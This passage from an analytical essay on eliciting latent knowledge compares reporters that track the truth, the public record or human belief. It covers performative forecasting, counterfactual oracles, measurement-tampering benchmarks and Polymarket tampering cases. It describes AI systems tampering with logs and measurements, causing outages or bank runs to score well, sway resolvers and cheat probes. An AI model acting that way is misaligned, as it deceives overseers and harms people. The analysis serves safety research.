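But when a plan swaps the diamond for a glass replica, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone. A person who believes this wrongly expects later footage to show an empty pedestal. The human simulator answers that the diamond is still there, and a person who believes that forecasts the footage correctly. If the person also asks the direct translator about replicas, its answers become as useful for forecasting as the human simulator's, but not more useful.

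The human simulator can also answer as a person would after watching all the later footage, because it already has access to the predictor's forecast of that footage. This is L, with the footage as the record. The Alignment Research Center argues that these answers are more useful to people than the truth, because they describe a world that works the way people expect.

A simulator that has to match future observations needs more computation, which might give the direct translator an advantage. The group replies that the predictor may be able to compute that the tampering will succeed before it has computed what really happened. It could then predict what the camera will show without computing where the diamond is, so predicting what a viewer will believe could still require less computation.

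### A resolution is a report

The question about tariffs on imports from India is resolved using news articles published after the cutoff. An official makes an announcement, a journalist writes about it, and a language model reads the article. Mistakes in this process are rare for an official announcement, and newspapers are unlikely to miss it. The question about a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine avoids mistakes by requiring a signed written agreement, which is much easier to confirm from newspapers than whether soldiers have stopped shooting.

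Careful question writers choose claims whose truth is almost the same thing as a public record. This makes the outcomes reliable enough to reject H, but it also means that T and R agree on nearly all the questions. Success on them is therefore weak evidence about what the reporter does with claims whose truth could more easily differ from the record.

Checking the resolver doesn't remove the problem. When Chandak and colleagues gave a model the source articles, it reproduced the expected answers to 95% of their training questions. That is good evidence that the answers matched the articles, but a mistake in an article would pass the same check.

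R can differ from T even when every record is correct, because researchers choose which records to keep. Turtel and colleagues discarded questions that their resolver couldn't answer with high confidence. Suppose there are 1,000 questions about whether a minister knew of a problem before a vote, and the true answer is yes for half of them. When the minister knew, a document proves it 40% of the time. When the minister didn't know, the resolver can confirm this only 5% of the time. The dataset then contains 200 questions whose answer is yes and 25 whose answer is no.

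A reporter that gives 0.5 to each of the 1,000 questions is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score on the 225 that resolve is 0.25. A reporter that answers 0.89 to each scores better, at about 0.10, because it predicts the recorded outcome, assuming there is one. The Alignment Research Center describes the same trick in reply to proposals that hide random parts of the input. A modified human simulator can give its best guess assuming the person was confident enough for the example to enter the training set.

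Researchers can avoid most of this by asking only questions that will resolve no matter which answer is correct, such as who wins an election. They could also count the discarded questions and treat a large number as a warning. Neither precaution helps when the record itself is wrong.

### Corrections and better evaluators

People correct many records, and the later versions are usually more accurate. For example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a first estimate of how many jobs employers added or cut in a month. It revises the estimate in each of the next two months, and once a year it adjusts the whole series to match a fuller count based mainly on unemployment insurance tax records.

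For the claim about June, T gives 0.9 and the predictor of the first estimate gives 0.1. Their scores are 0.81 and 0.01 when the first estimate comes out. If the annual adjustment shows that employers did cut jobs, the scores switch. Waiting for the correction therefore eliminates the reporter that predicted the first estimate, but not one that predicts the adjusted figure, since that reporter also gives 0.9.

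Even a corrected record can differ from the truth. Tax records leave out people who work for cash, and nobody will go back to count those who did so in a particular June. Corrections stop when people no longer have the means or a reason to look again. The mistakes that get corrected are also the ones people were able to find, so they are not a fair sample of all mistakes.

Two independent reviews can be used to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose one review finds 6 errors in a set of records, a second finds 4, and 3 of the errors are on both lists. The second review found half of the errors that the first one found, so we can estimate that its 4 errors are half of a total of 8. Together the reviews found 7 different errors, which leaves about one undiscovered. But this estimate leaves out errors that neither review could have detected, which are the ones that matter most when the model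 knows much more than the reviewers.

Some entrants for the ELK prizes proposed extrapolating from a sequence of increasingly careful evaluators. Let H(n) be the nth evaluator's judgment, and suppose that these judgments eventually converge on the correct ones. Researchers train the reporter on H(1) up to H(N), the judgment of the best evaluator they have, and hope that it generalises beyond these judgments to the truth.

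The Alignment Research Center replies that the reporter could learn H(M) instead, for some M greater than N. H(M) is a better evaluator than any in the training data, but some kinds of tampering can still fool it. If H(M) is simpler and faster to compute than direct translation, nothing in the training process favours the direct translator.

A possible fix is to label each judgment with its n. H(M) would then do badly on the early evaluators' judgments, because it wouldn't reproduce their mistakes. But the reporter can learn the whole function from n to H(n), and researchers would have to ask it about an n that never occurs in the data, like asking for the 500th revision in the jobs example. The most likely explanation for such a label is a typing error, so a model of how the data came about could predict almost anything.

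Giving the evaluators AI assistants doesn't change the argument much, because the Alignment Research Center already imagines the human simulator as copying the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps people train the next one, and so on. The group acknowledges that such a simulator might be too slow or complex to compete with the direct translator, or might be right about everything, but it thinks either claim would need a new argument.

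### Is the truth easier to decode?

The best reason for optimism is that R seems to take more steps to compute than T. To predict the jobs record, a model has to estimate what employers will do and then how the survey will mismeasure it. If the model represents the first estimate in a simple form, a simple probe may find it but be unable to add the survey's errors. Researchers could then select T even if they never have a record that distinguishes it from R.

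How large a training penalty on complexity must be to favour T depends on how accurate the records are. Suppose again that on 1% of questions T is 0.95 and R is 0.05. If R is correct about the record, its expected advantage on those questions is 0.81, or 0.0081 averaged over all questions. The penalty will favour T if it adds more than 0.0081 for R's extra machinery. If the researchers choose more reliable records and reduce the share of such questions to 0.1%, the penalty only has to add more than 0.00081. More accurate records therefore help even if some errors always remain.

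This argument assumes that T is simpler than R. In the comments under his 2022 post, Burns discussed a closely related assumption with someone else working on ELK, who thought the main question was whether reporting the truth is simpler than using everything the model knows to minimise the loss. Neither mentioned records, but R is the answer that minimises the loss when the loss is computed from outcomes.

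The commenter thought the truth is probably simpler, at least for some time after models surpass people. Something fairly crazy would have to happen for every known approach to fail, in the commenter's view, and testing the hypothesis seemed a key priority. But the commenter didn't find Burns's arguments very convincing, because if a model understands something that people don't, it is unclear why it would represent ordinary-language claims about it in a very simple way.

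Burns expected future models to represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), and asked how the two cases differed. Most of his 75–80% estimate came from the possibility that developers could easily modify a model to represent truth this way, for example with a suitable prompt. He guessed that the commenter might be at 60%. The two were not estimating quite the same thing, and neither number came from an experiment, so they mainly show that both considered the optimistic case more likely than not.

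The commenter also argued that a linear probe is far simpler than any procedure for calculating answers that look true, and that stricter consistency checks could rule out any remaining rivals. This is a good argument against an elaborate human simulator, but a weaker one against R, which passes the consistency checks and might also be linear. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* points out that many different linear probes get high accuracy, and that even random ones can do fairly well. So the fact that a linear probe predicts outcomes is not enough to show that it has found T.

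There is also a reason to think R could be simpler than T. Burns's motivating example was a future model that predicts news articles from their dates of publication. Such a model has to produce the record, and it needs the truth only where that helps it do so. The commenter found it unsurprising that a model would have clean internal features for things close to its own output, and Burns agreed. R is closer than T to a news predictor's output. The Alignment Research Center makes a similar point about proposals that limit how many of the predictor's activations a reporter may use. Determining what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true.

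Another commenter suggested that a language model might represent what the most accurate authors would write, rather than the truth. A probe that finds this representation could correctly predict what those authors will conclude about an open question and still repeat any error they all share. Burns thought the commenter's suggestion was probably right by default in many settings. He expected that representing the truth would help the model in at least some settings, such as when a prompt contains correct answers to questions that no person could answer. But somebody has to supply those answers, and a model that continues the list might be predicting the answer key rather than the truth.

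Developers might try to start with an honest reporter and keep it honest. For a weak predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions, and small updates might preserve it as the predictor improves. The Alignment Research Center doubts that the updates would stay small. A predictor can develop an entirely new way of representing the world that at first has little influence on its forecasts. Translating the new representation requires a large update, and adding a human simulator for that part alone may be easier.

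I think neither side is likely to be right for all questions. Models presumably have simple features for facts that many other forecasts depend on, such as whether a country is in recession. But if an obscure fact affects the model's forecasts only through one official report, the model may represent only R.

### Cases where truth and record are known to differ

Experiments could test whether a method selects T or R. Researchers would choose the probe using only questions with reliable records, on which T and R tie. They would then apply it to questions where they know that the record is wrong and that the mistake was foreseeable. They would need only a few such cases. If T is well calibrated and assigns the truth a probability of 0.9, while R assigns it 0.1, five independent cases keep the risk of confusing them below 1%. Researchers would have to keep the wrong records out of the training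 data because those records would push the probe toward R.

If the test cases are past corrections, the model may have read about them, and a probe that agrees with the corrected figure could be tracking what people now believe. Researchers would need corrections published after the model's release, or a setting they control. For example, they could use EleutherAI's models with Alice and Bob, treat Bob as the resolver, train the probe on questions he gets right, and test it on those he gets wrong.

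A simulated world would provide both the truth and the record for every question. But the Alignment Research Center warns that a reporter that translates directly in simulation may not do so in reality, and that building many realistic simulations is prohibitively difficult. Burns's commenter asked whether label-free methods work on systems such as Go programs. These would be a useful comparison because they don't learn from human sentences.

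Researchers could also edit the predictor's internal state until the reporter changes its answer, then rerun the rest of the computation. If the edit changes the predictor's estimate of June employment, its forecasts of tax receipts and consumer spending should change too. If the edit changes only the predicted record, it should mainly affect forecasts of headlines and of whatever reacts to them. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar proposal and found that a reporter could cheat by reading an edit to some small part of the state as a coded instruction and describing the consequences a person would expect. The test can therefore fail against a reporter trained to pass it, but it may still be informative about a simple probe whose training never included the test.

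In every known case, people eventually found out that the record was wrong. A reporter that predicts the results of the best investigation people can carry out would therefore pass every test based on these cases. Success would still be evidence about simplicity, because the probe would have selected the truth over the ordinary record without any outcome favouring the truth. It would not show how far this result extends to facts that no investigation could reach.

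When several candidates survive, the owner could avoid choosing between them. The commenter who worried about exponentially many truth-like features suggested searching for a consistent predictor that labels a new case differently from cases that are obviously fine. If there is none, the case is probably safe. Otherwise, the owner treats it as bad. A plan would have to pass both T and R, so a false record couldn't hide a theft that T detects. This method causes false alarms, and with enough strange predictors in the search, it would flag every plan. The commenter therefore wanted to exclude predictors that are too complicated or not salient enough, which only works if T is simple enough not to be excluded.

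## What if the AI system, or anyone else, can change the outcome?

The wrong records about jobs and the heatwave were honest mistakes, but people and AI systems with a stake in a result can also tamper with it so that the recorded outcome fits an answer or looks good. Suppose an AI system has given a probability of 0.9 to the claim "The company's website will go down on Friday." It could get the outage recorded in three ways.

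| Route | What the system does | Is the record correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the event | Overloads the website until it goes down | Yes |
| Changing the instrument or the record | Edits the log that monitors the website | No |
| Influencing the resolver or the wording | Persuades the person reading the log that a slow page counts as an outage | That depends on what "go down" means |

Better record-keeping doesn't help when the system has caused a real outage. The record is correct, T and R agree, and a probe that reports either one is accurate, but the score has still rewarded the system for taking down a website.

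### Announcing a forecast can change the event

A forecaster can change an outcome without access to any servers if people act on the forecast. When a newspaper predicts a bank run, its readers may cause one by withdrawing their money. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts of this kind. It calls them performative, a term that Perdomo and colleagues introduced to machine learning in 2020.

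The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most work on scoring rules still makes it.

Suppose that announcing q gives the event the probability

p = 0.2 + 0.6q

An announcement is accurate if q = p, and the only solution is q = 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues call this a fixed point. Putting p into the formula for the expected Brier score, q² − 2pq + p, gives

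expected loss = 0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q²

| Announcement (q) | Probability of the event (p) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The accurate announcement, 0.5, has the highest expected loss of all. The expected loss is the sum of p(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable the event is, and (q − p)², which measures how inaccurate the announcement is. Announcing 0.5 gives 0.25 + 0 = 0.25, while announcing 1 gives 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The false certainty adds 0.04 to the loss, but it also makes the event more predictable, which lowers the loss by 0.09. Announcing 0 also gives 0.20, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer causing the event to preventing it.

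Weaker influence produces smaller errors. If each increase in q raises p by α times as much, and α is less than 0.5, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

q − p = α(q − 0.5)

The best-scoring announcement is therefore exaggerated in whichever direction it already leans. With p = 0.56 + 0.2q, the accurate announcement is 0.7, but the best-scoring one is 0.767, which results in a probability of 0.713. This exaggeration of about 0.05 lowers the expected loss only from 0.210 to 0.207. If the best value of q falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the forecaster announces 0 or 1. The error is never larger than α/2, so a forecast that hardly anyone acts on is still nearly honest. This agrees with the general bound that Oesterheld and colleagues prove.

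They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring announcement is almost never exactly accurate unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 1. In 948 simulated cases with five possible results each, the distance between the announced probabilities and the ones they brought about averaged 0.10.

Their bank-run example shows that the harm can go beyond inaccuracy. The probability of a run is

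p = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

which makes announcements of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all accurate. If the newspaper announces 0.1, the bank will probably be fine. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 for announcing 0.1 and the same for announcing 0.9. But announcing that a run is certain makes its probability 0.946 and has an expected loss of only 0.054, the lowest available. An AI system that maximised its expected score would therefore cause a bank run, even though it could have been perfectly accurate without one.

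### Changing the score or the training

Oesterheld and colleagues find a better scoring rule for yes-or-no questions, which brings the best announcement as close as desired to an accurate one, provided that the strength of the influence has a known limit. However, any such rule has to penalise the same small error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. When several announcements are accurate, as in the bank-run example, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest, regardless of what would be good for the bank. With three or more possible results, no proper scoring rule works.

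Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model where the user can audit the expert. Real forecasts seem hard to audit, since the auditor may need to know how likely the event would have been if the forecast had not been announced.

A more promising approach is to change how training uses the score. In the first example, if the forecaster announces 0.9, the probability of the event becomes 0.74. Training then holds that probability fixed and moves the forecaster to the announcement that scores best against it, which is 0.74. This announcement changes the probability to 0.644, and repeating the step gives 0.586, 0.552 and so on towards 0.5. Each step rewards the forecaster for matching the probability that followed its previous announcement, and never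 for changing that probability. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning procedures of this type converge to accurate announcements under suitable conditions.

If several announcements are accurate, the starting point determines which one the procedure reaches. In the bank-run example, a forecaster who starts at 0.5 ends up at 0.1, and one who starts at 0.7 ends up at 0.9. A forecaster's starting point isn't a good way to settle whether a bank survives, but nothing pushes the forecaster towards the run.

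The studies by Turtel, Chandak and their colleagues trained models on events that had already happened, so the models' answers could not affect the outcomes. If developers instead published a model's live forecasts and reinforced the ones that scored best, they would reward the model for influencing outcomes as well as for predicting them accurately.

The comparison between T and H is less vulnerable, because every candidate answers questions about the same events. Suppose somebody announces 1 in the first example, which raises the event's probability to 0.8 and gives the announcement an expected loss of 0.20. An unpublished T that takes the announcement into account answers 0.8 and has an expected loss of 0.16. But if H still gives its answer from before the announcement, 0.5, its expected loss is 0.25. The announcement then beats H, even though the announcer may have known nothing that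 other people didn't. Researchers can avoid this by keeping all the candidates' answers sealed until the events are over.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Sealing the answers is easy in a one-off test, but people usually want to read forecasts while they are still useful. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design called the counterfactual oracle, which lets people do so and still scores only unread answers. The paper uses "oracle" to mean an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions.

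1. The oracle gives an answer o to a question about some quantity F that a machine can measure later.
2. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. They call this an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automated program waits for F and gives the oracle a proper score S(F, o).
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

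The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Since nobody reads the answers that count, F can't depend on them, and the assumption behind proper scoring holds again. The best answer is E(F | erasure), the expected value of F if no one sees the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains this with a causal diagram, in which what happens in the actual world after people read the answer has no effect on the oracle's reward. The oracle therefore has no incentive to influence it.

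In the first example, suppose the event has a probability of 0.4 if nobody publishes a forecast. The counterfactual oracle reports 0.4. Once people read this forecast, the probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.44, so the forecast is off by 0.04. An ordinary score would instead favour announcing 0 or 1, either of which would be off by 0.2.

Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small experiment with 26 fictional companies whose profits, if nobody saw a forecast, ranged from 0 to 25. When people did see the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, a public forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle, a small neural network, was trained only on forecasts that were erased before anyone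 saw them, so its training rewarded a forecast of 6 for this company. It learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were erased, but its error on published forecasts never went to zero.

For some questions, people need a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. If the SmartVault's owner asks whether a plan will lose the diamond, "yes, unless somebody intervenes" is more useful than an accurate prediction of what will happen after the owner reads the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that people who ask about future risks want self-negating prophecies.

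If the design erases 1% of answers, it needs about 2,900 questions to get 29 scored outcomes. *Counterfactual Planning* suggests a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning. Nobody then has to give up a real answer, but the oracle depends on that model to predict what would happen if no one read its answer.

What people do after an erasure also matters. If they ask a second oracle the same question and read its answer, the first oracle will predict a world that contains the second one's forecast. They also have to let the event play out as it would have otherwise. For example, if they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must be willing to test it after an erasure, or the automated program will have nothing to measure.

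Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automated program, but this doesn't cover the other two routes. An oracle that could edit the measurement of F would still gain from doing so, whether or not anyone read its answer.

### Past events, and systems that can't act

Using past events also prevents anyone from influencing the outcome, since a forecast made in 2026 can't change who won an election in 2025. But somebody can still change the record of a past event or persuade whoever interprets it, and the outcome may already have leaked to the model.

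Another precaution is to use an answerer that has no means of changing anything. A linear probe with fixed weights only computes a number. It doesn't compare the consequences of different numbers, and if the number goes into a sealed file, it can't affect anything before the outcome arrives. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend a similar precaution in a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This makes it much harder for the oracle to persuade people of anything, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, because a single published number was enough to change the event in the first example. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise using this oracle for questions whose correct answer stays the same after people hear it.

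Even if the probe is harmless, the model it reads may not be. Suppose the model is an agent with access to the company's servers, and it plans to take down the website on Friday. A probe that reports T would correctly give nearly 1, which is a very useful warning. But including this question in the comparison with human forecasts would be misleading. People might reasonably say 0.05, for a loss of 0.90 against almost zero for T. That difference would come entirely from the agent's knowledge of its own plan, so it would not show whether the model knows more than people do about drug trials or rivers.

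Scoring the agent itself would be worse. If an event has a probability of 0.5 and the agent leaves it alone, the agent's best expected loss is 0.25. If the agent forces the event to happen and answers 1, its loss is zero. The safest outcome targets are therefore events that the answering system can't affect, through its answers or otherwise.

### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

When a system can falsify the measurements, its internal state may still reveal the tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets to test this. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer that the detection methods don't have access to in the cases that matter.

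The examples are split into a trusted set and an untrusted set. In the trusted set, all the measurements match the truth, because the situations are simple enough for people to rule out tampering. The untrusted set also contains fake positives, in which every measurement is positive but the truth is negative. T and the record predictor disagree on these fake positives, so the benchmark tests almost directly which of the two a method finds.

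| Dataset | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three checks on whether a Python object still contains a diamond | Code built from 29 simple templates that never fool the checks |
| Generated stories | GPT-4's guesses at what an auditor would find after an AI tries to reach a profit target | Simply written stories with fewer variations |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions or a film reference | Texts rewritten without the instructions that imitate these features |
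| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | Programs of at most four lines |

In one fake positive from the diamond dataset, the code swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock. It also replaces two of the vault's functions, so that one reports a diamond's shine and the other prints a description that includes a diamond. All three checks therefore pass.

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the falsified ones. They then tried several ways of getting the truth out of it:

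- Train a new probe on the trusted examples only, and hope that it follows the truth when the measurements stop doing so.
- Look for evidence of tampering. If some measurements are positive and others negative, somebody may have tampered and partly failed. Train a probe to tell these mixed cases from trusted ones, and apply it to cases where every measurement is positive.
- Train a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones. They call this dirtiness probing.
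- Remove the record from the activations. Find the direction that separates untrusted examples with all-positive measurements from the rest, delete it, and train a probe on the trusted examples with what remains.

Roger and colleagues also tried a fifth method, exclusion fine-tuning, which leaves out part of the untrusted data when training the model to predict whether all the measurements will be positive. They scored every method by its AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones. A probe that only predicts the measurements should do little better than 0.5, since the measurements are all positive in both cases. The researchers also trained a model on the true answers to serve as a ceiling.

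On the diamond dataset, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper's summary table lists all four as close to the ceiling, which contradicts its discussion of the results, where none are close. On the stories, looking for evidence of tampering worked best. Dirtiness probing and deleting the record also helped, but no method came near the ceiling, which was nearly perfect. Some probes trained only on trusted stories did worse than chance, meaning they tended to score the fakes above the real ones. On text properties, looking for evidence of tampering again beat the baselines but did not come close to the ceiling.

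The new methods failed on the programs, where the simple baselines did better. The model was also worse at predicting the measurements there, with an AUROC of 0.80 for whether all of them would be positive, compared with 0.93 for the diamonds. Even the model trained on true answers did poorly. It's hard to find a model's knowledge of tampering if the model predicts poorly what the instruments will show.

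These experiments are three years old, and the models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The experiments also leave some doubt about what the successful probes detected. The diamond test excluded cases in which the diamond was still there but some check would have passed without it, so a probe that detects tampering would do as well as one that detects the diamond. The owner could use either probe to discourage tampering, but would need the diamond probe to find out whether the diamond is still there.

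The most successful method also depends on failed attempts at tampering, which fool one check but not another. The researchers wrote the tampering in these datasets themselves, and some of it failed in this way. A capable system might tamper only when it expects to fool every check at once, as with the single screen in front of both cameras. The method would then have no failed attempts to train on.

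### A thermometer and a map

Disputes over altered outcomes have already arisen, because bets worth millions of dollars now depend on a single instrument or web page. The best-documented cases involve Polymarket, a site where users bet on events.

In April 2026, Polymarket was settling bets on the daily high in Paris using one thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport. Its reading jumped to 22°C on the evening of April 6, after an afternoon at around 18°C, and reached 22°C again on April 15 (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*). Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) reports that in the first spike the reading rose four degrees in twelve minutes, and that the rise was gone five minutes later. Bettors won roughly $15,000 on the first spike and $20,000 on the second. The two contracts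 had attracted about $1.4 million in bets, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. Meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, according to NPR (2026), but the popular theory that someone used a battery-powered hairdryer is speculation from online forums. When these reports appeared in late April, the tampering was suspected but not proven, and nobody had been arrested.

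Tampering with the thermometer would have been easy. Clubic reports that it stood next to a public road, behind a fence one metre high, with no camera covering it. Nearby stations recorded nothing unusual, so a rule that compared several stations would have caught the spike. Polymarket switched to a thermometer at another airport, Le Bourget, but each bet still depends on one instrument.

In the other case, somebody certainly changed the record. Polymarket settled bets on the war in Ukraine using an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organisation in Washington. In November 2025 the map briefly showed a Russian advance in the city of Myrnohrad. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the edit coincided with the resolution of a bet on whether Russia would capture the city by mid-November,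 and that the advance then disappeared from the map.

ISW (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologised for it. Its statement doesn't mention betting or give a motive, and it dates the edit to the night of November 15–16, somewhat later than 404 Media does. Responsible Statecraft reports that a member of ISW's staff apparently made the edit. ISW now posts a note on the map while its team is making changes, and asks readers to rely on the map only after a second note marks the day's changes as final. A resolver that waits for the final version would avoid a brief edit like this one, but not an edit that survives the review.

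Tampering of this kind probably wouldn't favour T or H, since neither the model nor the public would have expected it. If both gave a probability of 0.05 to a high of 22°C in Paris, each would have a Brier loss of 0.90. But a system that planned the tampering, or that had read about similar cases and knew the thermometer was poorly guarded, could get a lower loss by predicting the false reading.

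### The people who decide what happened

Some questions can't be settled by an instrument, so a person or group has to decide. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, which *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days, the answer stands. If somebody objects, people who own UMA's digital tokens vote, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens. Buying enough tokens to control the vote should cost more than anyone could win, which is how the system protects against bribery.

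But the vote determines the official answer, so an "incorrect" vote is just one that differs from the result. A voter who wants to keep their tokens should therefore vote for whatever they expect the others to choose. That is usually the truth if the truth is obvious. In an ambiguous case, the outcome meant to separate truth from predicted human belief is itself partly a prediction of what other people will say.

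In March 2025, a $7 million Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States resolved to yes, although neither country had confirmed a deal. Malwa (2025) reports that many users suspected a large token holder of swaying the vote on the resolution. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* states this as fact. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had resolved too soon but denied that this was a "market failure" and gave no refunds. There is good evidence that the resolution was wrong, but the claim that someone bought or planned it is an accusation.

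The wording of a question can also force a wrong answer, even if nobody tampers with the outcome. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a market on the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess. The organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market could record only one.

On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit an open area outside Beit Shemesh. Users of a prediction market had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the market's rules, an intercepted missile didn't count as a strike, so the people who had bet on "no" might win if Fabian changed "missile" to "interceptor fragments" in his report.

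*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed. Strangers politely asked Fabian to correct the report. Someone circulated a fabricated email in which he agreed to. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Then a man calling himself Haim sent a series of threats, claimed that Fabian was costing him and others $900,000, and gave details about Fabian's family. The Washington Post (2026) reviewed one of the messages. Fabian went to the police and didn't change the report. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

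Cases like these appear to be uncommon. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those that UMA has settled. This is only a rough guide to how common tampering is, because many disputes are probably honest disagreements and successful tampering may never lead to a dispute. For example, if Fabian had quietly edited his article, nobody would have had grounds to dispute the market about Beit Shemesh.

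*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* proposes having language models settle most questions and leaving the ambiguous ones to people. Nobody can pressure a language model by threatening its family, but it still relies on the same articles and maps as a human resolver, and an AI system that can publish text might be able to influence what the resolver reads. Researchers can at least keep the system's answers from the resolver, as Turtel and colleagues did. It also helps if the system answers with just a number, because then it can't include an argument for a generous reading of the question.

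An AI system might also try to find out how its answers are scored. Learning this would make later tampering easier, but it isn't outcome tampering itself, because it doesn't change any result.

### How much tampering it takes

Random errors in the record make little difference to the comparison between T and H, but a few deliberate changes can reverse it. In the earlier test of 29 questions, with T correct at 0.8 and H at 0.5, somebody could do this by picking events that happened and changing their records to "no".

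| Records changed | Chance that H has the better total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 5 | 54% |

Each changed record lowers T's total lead by 0.6, because T goes from 0.21 ahead on that question to 0.39 behind. The lead averages 0.09 per question, so changing 15% of the records reduces it to zero.

Gamblers don't care which candidate wins, so they are unlikely to choose their targets this way, but an AI system that cares which probe its developers use might. Researchers can make this harder by using questions that nobody bets on and spreading them over many unrelated sources. The 15% stays the same with a larger test, but on 290 questions it comes to about 44 records. If each record has a separate source, the tamperer has to tamper with all of those sources without anyone noticing.

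## What can be done about questions that never resolve?

Tampering is a danger only where there is a record to tamper with. Many questions never produce one, for at least six reasons.

| Why no outcome arrives | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The fact left no trace | How many people stood in a town's market square at noon on a certain day in 1640? | Nothing, if the traces are really gone |
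| The fact is a private state | Is Alice happy with her job? | Asking her, if she answers honestly |
| The condition never occurs | How many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 under a federal mask mandate? | Experiments on similar cases |
| The event is too far away | How many people will pandemics kill over the next century? | Nearer events that bear on it |
| The wording is ambiguous | Will the city be safer next year? | Better wording |
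| People disagree about values | Should the law treat owning a gun as a basic liberty? | Agreement on values, which no measurement can supply |

Ambiguous wording is the easiest problem to deal with. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to fewer murders next year and 0.2 to fewer burglaries. Any single probability that next year will be "safer" then depends on how people will use the word. If the researchers ask about murders and burglaries separately, both questions resolve.

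Value questions are the hardest, because there may be no fact for T to be about. If so, the best a probe can do is give a score that signals it has no answer. Questions in the first four rows usually have a right answer, even if nobody will ever find it out. The perfectly faked vault, where no experiment would reveal the theft, belongs in the first row.

Conditional questions need extra care because some appear to resolve. If a government imposes a mask mandate, people can count the deaths that follow. But Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, warn against inferring a mandate's effect from such forecasts, because a severe outbreak also makes a mandate more likely. Suppose severe and mild outbreaks are equally common and kill 400,000 and 200,000 people without a mandate. A mandate prevents 10% of the deaths in either case, and governments impose one in 80% of severe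 outbreaks and 20% of mild ones. Deaths then average 324,000 with a mandate and 240,000 without. A forecaster who wants a good score should give those two numbers, even though a mandate reduces deaths in both kinds of outbreak.

### Accessible and inaccessible information

Christiano calls the information people can get out of a model this way accessible, and the rest inaccessible. He counts information as accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that supplies what they can check would supply it as well. People can check a prediction of what Alice will say next by waiting for her to say it. They have no such check on a claim about what she is thinking, even if the model represents her thoughts in order to predict her words. Some of his other examples pair an accessible record with the inaccessible fact behind it, such as what a bank statement shows and how much money there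 really is, or what the news shows of events 5,000 miles away and what is happening there.

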